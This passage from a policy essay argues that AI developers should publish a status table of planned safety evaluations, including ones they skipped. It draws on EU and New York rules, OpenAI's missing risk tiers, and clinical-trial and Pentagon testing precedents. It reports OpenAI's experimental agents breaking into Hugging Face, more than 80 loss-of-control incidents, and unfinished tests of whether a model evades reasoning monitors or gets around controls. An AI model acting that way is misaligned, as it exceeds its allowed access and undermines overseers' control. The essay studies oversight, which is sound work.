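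Larkmoor's smaller October model, which scored below the March model on every biology test, would meet the second condition. The company would still have to compare the two models' safeguards, since a weaker model with no filters can be more dangerous than a stronger one with good filters. If the March model later lost its status as a safe reference, Larkmoor would have six months to find another or complete the testing it had skipped.

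OpenAI would have had more trouble with GPT-5.5 Pro. Its gain in biochemistry was much larger than GPT-5.5's, so OpenAI would have had to argue that the difference did not materially raise the risk. OpenAI could also have treated Pro as another version of GPT-5.5, since a single Model Report can cover several versions. But Samwald and colleagues say the report may need updating when a model uses more computation to answer. If the extra computation materially changed what Pro could do, OpenAI would have had to complete the update before release and give the AI Office access within five business days of confirming the update.

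A developer that uses the exemption must justify it in the Model Report. It can then skip outside evaluation for that risk, and if the model as a whole qualifies, it does not have to publish a summary. The public therefore learns least when the developer has inferred results instead of testing for them.

### New York: fewer records than first proposed

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so developers have no duties under it as of December 2026.

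The rewrite removed most of the bill's record-keeping requirements. An earlier version of the New York State Senate bill would have required large developers to keep an unredacted copy of their safety protocol, with "records and dates of any updates or revisions." An investigator could have used those records to check whether a company had removed a promised test shortly before release. *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), which replaced the original text, explicitly requires record-keeping only for redactions. A developer that removes information from a published document must keep the full version for five years, but it doesn't have to keep test schedules, canceled bookings or reasons for dropping an evaluation.

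Otherwise the New York rules on frameworks, transparency reports and misleading statements follow California's almost word for word. But California requires a framework that "describes how" a developer approaches each topic, while New York requires one that "describes in detail how" the developer handles it. A New York regulator could cite the words "in detail" to object to an entry as vague as "appropriate human testing."

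The attorney general can seek a penalty when a large developer fails to publish a required document, makes a forbidden statement, fails to report a safety incident or fails to follow its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Private citizens cannot sue under the act.

New York's law also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to administer it. That office may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" if they would help safety and transparency. It could therefore propose a rule requiring developers to publish a table of planned evaluations and what happened to each, without waiting for the legislature, but it is not obliged to do so.

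### The dispute over OpenAI's missing risk tiers

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. The first accusation, in February 2026, was about safeguards on a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said the group had misread its Preparedness Framework, but Fortune (2026) reported that the company also called the framework's wording "ambiguous." OpenAI said the model needed the extra safeguards only if it combined high hacking ability with long-range autonomy, and that testing had not shown such autonomy.

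The second accusation came in September and is more closely related to missing evaluations. In May, OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework to meet the requirements of California and the EU. The Midas Project says that OpenAI promised in it to give each new model a risk tier from 1 to 3 in each of four categories: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra did not assign tiers or mention them.

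Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, told Fortune, "Once you’ve set the rules, you have to follow through." OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance and that the May document explained how its practices fit specific legal requirements.

The May framework is less definite than the accusation suggests. OpenAI wrote that it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable," and that it publishes "details of these assessments in system cards or in other reporting." It did not promise in so many words to print a tier in every card. The four categories also differ a good deal:

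| Category | Tiers in the May framework | What the GPT-6 Astra card reports |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offense | Three | "Critical" under the Preparedness Framework; no tier |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Three | "High" for biology, as a precaution; no tier |
| Harmful manipulation | None; OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" | No tier |
| Loss of control | Three, mostly "exploratory" | Many tests of related behavior; no tier |

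For cyber offense and weapons, a reader can nearly work out the tier, so mostly just the label is missing. The description of Tier 3 for cyber offense closely matches OpenAI's definition of Critical, and Tier 2 for weapons, like High, is about meaningful help to novices. OpenAI had published no tiers for harmful manipulation, and it said that monitoring after release may address the danger better than testing before it.

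The missing tier matters most for loss of control. The Preparedness Framework has a category for AI that speeds up AI research, which overlaps with this danger, but none for loss of control as a whole. In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI reported that the model was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as unauthorized transactions or getting around controls, in realistic office and browsing tasks. This evidence is relevant but doesn't settle the tier, because under the May framework Tier 2 depends partly on whether a model can reliably evade detection, including by people or programs that read its written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute had been unable to finish some of its tests of whether Astra could do that. The card reports many separate results but doesn't include an overall judgment of the risk.

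OpenAI published no tiers in these three cards, but its staff may still have assigned them and left them out, or put them in the report for the AI Office instead. This is easy to imagine because, in its May framework, OpenAI describes the EU's Model Report and California's transparency report as one document with two names, although the first goes to a regulator and the second must be public.

If OpenAI did assign a tier for loss of control under its framework, the tier seems to have been a "result" that California required it to summarize. If it did not, it has to rely on the phrase "where appropriate and practicable," or on its warning that these tiers were exploratory. OpenAI could answer that the law requires only summaries, and that the Preparedness levels and alignment tests in the cards were enough. That answer is fairly convincing for cyberattacks and biology, but much less so for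 loss of control. If OpenAI did not assign a tier, it could have avoided the argument by saying so in one sentence of the Astra card and giving the reason, such as incomplete monitoring tests.

In Europe, Samwald and colleagues require measurable tiers for all four of these dangers, including manipulation, and at least one tier in each that the model has not reached. OpenAI's public framework has no tiers for manipulation. If Critical corresponds to Tier 3, Astra has also already reached the highest tier listed for cyber offense. OpenAI calls the public document a summary, so the full version it must give the AI Office may contain the missing tiers.

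### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, mainly over the July attack in which OpenAI's experimental agents broke into Hugging Face. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. Bonta is asking for court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation of the unfair competition law.

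The case could still affect how developers write about testing. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while failing to follow its own internal policies. California's unfair competition law covers "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices," according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). That law is not limited to catastrophic risk or to the frameworks that SB 53 requires. If Bonta wins on this point, a developer that claims thorough testing in a system card but leaves out a canceled test might face a claim under the older law too.

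OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit seemed to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published since the attack, and said the company would keep working with the attorney general's office.

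The complaint also suggests how much more a regulator can learn than the public. OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. After Bonta opened an investigation and sent a subpoena, the company acknowledged more than 80. Bonta alleges that it still refused to give details of all of them, and that much of what it provided was already public or partly blacked out.

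## What disclosure rules have achieved in other fields, and what they cost

AI disclosure laws are too new to show whether developers test better when they have to report on what they planned. Medicine, psychology and weapons procurement have had similar rules for longer, and published plans there have made missing results much easier to catch. But many people still depart from their plans without saying so, and the evidence that publishing plans improves the work is fairly weak.

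### Heart trials before and after registration

Researchers in a clinical trial usually measure several outcomes, such as deaths, heart attacks and blood pressure. They name one as the primary outcome and judge the treatment by it. If they choose it after seeing the data, they can pick whichever outcome happened to improve. If a useless drug has a 2.5 percent chance of appearing to help on any one outcome, it has about a 22 percent chance (1 − 0.975¹⁰) of appearing to help on at least one of ten independent outcomes.

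Clinical trial registration is meant to prevent researchers from dropping or changing planned outcomes without disclosing it. Before a trial starts, researchers enter the outcomes they plan to measure in a public, dated database. A 1997 law required the main US registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, and many major journals later made registration a condition of publication.

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, compared 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) had funded each trial with more than $500,000 a year.

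| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Significant benefit on the primary outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |

The best sign that registration contributed to the change is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular outcome. If their researchers had been free to present that outcome as the main one, 12 to 14 of the 25 trials (48 to 56 percent) could have reported success, which is close to the earlier rate.

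Kaplan and Irvin could rule out some other explanations. Researchers compared treatments with placebos about as often in both periods, for example, so the later drugs were not held to a tougher comparison. But ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to add anything, and the institute had become more involved in designing the trials. Kaplan and Irvin say their study cannot show causation.

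The funding dates are another reason for caution. Twelve of the 25 later trials first received funding before 1997, so their researchers cannot have registered them on ClinicalTrials.gov at the outset. Registration may have limited what those researchers could report at the end, but it can't have changed how they planned the trials.

### Outcomes that changed without notice

Registration only helps if someone compares the finished paper with the registered plan. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, made this comparison for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015. All five journals had endorsed CONSORT, guidelines under which authors should report every planned outcome and explain any changes. The team counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the authors had declared the change.

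Even by that lenient rule, 58 of the 67 trials had discrepancies. Authors correctly reported 76 percent of their planned primary outcomes and 55 percent of their secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes without saying they were new, an average of more than five per trial.

The team sent the journals a correction letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The New England Journal of Medicine and JAMA rejected all 31 letters they received. The Lancet published 16 of 20, after an average of 150 days. Some editors defended the changes. Those at the Annals of Internal Medicine, for example, suggested that switching outcomes was acceptable if it didn't affect a trial's main results.

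COMPare had no comparison group of unregistered trials, so it can't show whether registration improved reporting. It does show that registration and a journal's public promise are not enough to ensure complete reports. The registry was still useful, because nobody could have counted the 365 additions without dated plans.

Checking each trial took between one and seven hours, partly because authors often described the same outcome in different words in the plan and the paper. Larkmoor could spare its readers most of that work by using the same identifiers, such as BIO-07, in the plan and the system card. No outside editor can refuse to publish an AI developer's system card until the gaps are explained. The editors in COMPare had that power but seldom used it.

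### Preregistration in psychology

Psychologists have gone further with a format called the Registered Report, in which a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish the study before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel and colleagues, 2021) examined the first hypothesis in each of 71 Registered Reports and 152 randomly chosen ordinary papers. The results supported that hypothesis in 96 percent of the ordinary papers and 44 percent of the Registered Reports.

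A plausible explanation is that researchers with guaranteed publication have little reason to hide a disappointing result or make it look better. But researchers were not randomly assigned to the two formats. Some may choose a Registered Report because they already doubt the hypothesis, perhaps when repeating someone else's surprising experiment.

Ordinary preregistration, without the guarantee, may do much less. In a comparison of 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that weren't preregistered, 69 percent of the preregistered studies and 68 percent of the others had positive results. The preregistered studies did look better designed. 55 percent of them used a statistical power calculation to choose the sample size, compared with 23 percent of the others, and their median sample was 216 people rather than 116. This comes closest to showing that people who publish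 their plans do better work, but these researchers had volunteered to preregister and may have been more careful to begin with.

Preregistered psychology studies often depart from their plans. *Selective Hypothesis Reporting in Psychology* (van den Akker and colleagues, 2023) compares 459 preregistrations with the articles that followed. About 52 percent of the studies left out at least one planned hypothesis, and 57 percent added at least one unplanned hypothesis. The added hypotheses were not clearly more likely to have significant results, so carelessness may explain many of the changes.

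An AI developer could use the more promising format. For example, before the laboratory trial began, Larkmoor could sign an agreement requiring an outside evaluator to publish the result, whatever it is, or a notice if the company cancels the trial.

### The Pentagon's testing office

The closest model for a status table comes from the US military. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983, after scandals over weapons such as the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam. The office approves plans for testing weapons under realistic conditions, then reports to the Defense Secretary and Congress on whether the testing was adequate. By law, manufacturers cannot take part in these tests, according to *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight. AI developers, by contrast, run most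 of their own evaluations.

DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, a chapter on the fighter jet in the office's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), contains most of what a good table would. Testers conducted three of the nine cybersecurity tests planned for fiscal 2025. DOT&E explains that the cyber test team had lost many of its people and that the program's funding priorities had also limited testing. Planners were moving the remaining tests to fiscal 2026. DOT&E also wrote that it was "unable to assess" the operational effectiveness of one version of the aircraft's software for lack of adequate testing.

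The response to these gaps was mixed. The military had not released that software to its field units by the end of the fiscal year. But it had accepted 158 aircraft with newer hardware, although testers had not completed any dedicated operational testing of that hardware in the form planned for production. None of the 158 was ready for combat. The program set aside a retired test aircraft for cybersecurity testing, but its transfer was late. DOT&E repeated a recommendation for deeper cyber testing that it had made in each of its three previous annual reports. Its independence let it publish the gap every year, but it lacked the money and staff to close it.

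The public then lost easy access to such findings. On July 30, 2026, DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website, as POGO documented. The Defense Department called this "a proactive measure designed to strengthen U.S. operational security posture." Anyone who knew the address could still open many of the files on the site, and POGO posted copies. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross pointed out in a letter (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026) that the law requires an unclassified version of the annual report and that all the missing reports were already unclassified. The next annual report should show whether testers ran the deferred F-35 tests, but the public may not get to read it.

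In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also ordered the office cut from 126 authorized civilian posts to 30. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that staffing had recovered to 45 posts by September 2025. The number of programs the office oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly because some had finished testing or ended. GAO, Congress's auditor, found that the reorganization had streamlined some processes but left staff with more work than they could handle. It warned of a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults, but identified no case of this.

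### Objections to a rule for AI developers

If Larkmoor had to explain every planned evaluation it didn't run, it might plan fewer. It could cut its list from 40 to 25, keep the easy ones and report that it had finished them all. Something similar may be happening in the Pentagon. DOT&E staff told GAO that the military services could use fast-track programs to avoid testing requirements, and in February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 such programs. The staff were warning about what might happen, but the services do have an incentive to avoid the requirements this way.

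A published list would at least let readers see the cut and ask what happened to the other 15 evaluations. Now they see neither list. An outsider with the power to reject a thin plan would be a stronger check. In February 2025, DOT&E approved a plan for testing the F-35's suitability, which includes its reliability, on condition that the testers fix the plan's shortfalls. They submitted an amendment in May, and DOT&E approved it in July.

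The Pentagon's explanation for removing its reports is a version of another objection, that a list of gaps shows attackers where to look. If Larkmoor disclosed that nobody had tested its filters in Arabic, some people would try Arabic. How much this would help them is debatable and has not been measured. Attackers can already try Arabic on a public model in a few minutes, while customers have no way to find out what the company planned to test. The F-35 chapter shows that an entry can be useful without giving sensitive details. Readers learn that most of the year's cyber tests did not take place, but not which parts of the aircraft they would have covered. If a biology entry would describe a promising route to a weapon, Larkmoor should leave out the details.

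The list could also hurt Larkmoor in court. If someone used its model to make a dangerous virus, the victims' lawyers would quote the row showing that the company had deferred BIO-07. But a lawsuit could expose the laboratory booking and internal emails anyway, and a gap that Larkmoor had disclosed, with a reason and temporary safeguards, would probably look better than one it had hidden. This is only a legal argument, though, and a cautious company lawyer may still advise vaguer entries.

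Time is a weaker objection. New models can come out eight weeks apart and Larkmoor's trial alone takes six, but a reporting rule would only require the company to disclose that the trial was unfinished at release. McCaslin and colleagues argue that a common standard can make reporting more efficient under commercial pressure, because staff no longer have to work out what is essential. Even at half an hour per entry, Larkmoor's 40-entry table would take 20 hours, not counting any argument over what the missing tests mean for the release.

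The best-supported objection is that entries would become boilerplate. Van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues compared psychologists' preregistrations with their published studies, and urged researchers to write more specific plans, follow them more faithfully and report deviations more openly. AI developers already leave out much simpler information. Reuel and colleagues compared matching reports from developers and outside evaluators, and found that the developers had filled in none of the fields needed to reproduce a result, while the outside evaluators had filled in 16.6 percent.

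A badly written rule would accept "Not completed because of operational constraints" as an explanation. A better one would require details like those in Larkmoor's status table, such as the specific obstacle and a new date, and someone would have to send vague entries back. Medicine gives some reason for hope. In Kaplan and Irvin's sample, 5 of the 30 earlier papers included a diagram accounting for participants at each stage of the trial. After CONSORT made such diagrams a standard expectation, 14 of the 25 later papers included one, though 11 still did not.

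### Weighing the remedies

Four remedies would answer some of these objections, though each creates a problem of its own:

| Remedy | What it would help with | Main weakness | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A minimum list set by someone else | Thin plans | Developers may do only the minimum | DOT&E shows that outside approval of plans is workable, but not that it improves the product |
| Redaction with a third party's statement | Details that could help attackers | Readers have to trust the third party | Argument only |
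| Disclosure to a regulator alone | Attackers, lawsuits and trade secrets | Outsiders cannot check the list | COMPare and DOT&E both suggest that public access matters |
| Protection for candid reports | Lawsuits and vague entries | It could shield a reckless decision | Argument only |

A minimum list of evaluations would be the most effective way to stop developers from shrinking their plans. A government AI security institute could require, say, ten evaluations for every model above a certain capability, including at least one direct test of whether the model gives beginners dangerous help. The institute would have to update the list often, because new models soon score near the maximum on old tests. It should let a developer substitute a better test and explain why. The developer would still publish its own longer plan, so that readers could see whether it had stopped at the required ten.

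Redaction suits the few entries that are dangerous to print. McCaslin and colleagues designed their proposal for sensitive details of tests that developers had run, but it would work for missing tests too. The institute might write: "We have read the two hidden entries. Larkmoor ran neither test, and its conclusion about beginners depends on one of them." The institute should explain how the missing tests affect the company's conclusions, because readers would learn very little from hearing only that it had seen the entries.

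The European approach is roughly to have companies disclose only to a regulator, and they would probably be more candid with an official than with the public. But the regulator then has to do all the checking. GAO found that some of DOT&E's remaining staff lacked the expertise to oversee their programs, and a new AI regulator could easily have the same trouble. The COMPare team could check 67 trials without anyone's permission because the registry was public. It would be better to publish a short row for every test and give the regulator the full entries.

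Protection for candid reports should be narrow. A regulator could promise not to penalize a company for publishing an accurate, timely entry about a test it did not run. The company would still be liable for releasing a dangerous model, breaking a commitment to run the test, or publishing a false entry. COMPare's scoring similarly treated a declared change as correct reporting. If Larkmoor admitted that it had deferred BIO-07, the regulator would not penalize it for the admission, but Larkmoor would still have to defend releasing the model without the trial.

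A regulator could also collect the missing evidence. Before introducing a rule, it could count the tests that each developer drops without explanation from one system card to the next. It could then require status tables for biology and cyberattacks a year before other areas, and compare how the two groups change. With only a handful of developers, the results would be rough, but they would show whether plans were getting shorter and whether companies were finishing more of their deferred tests.
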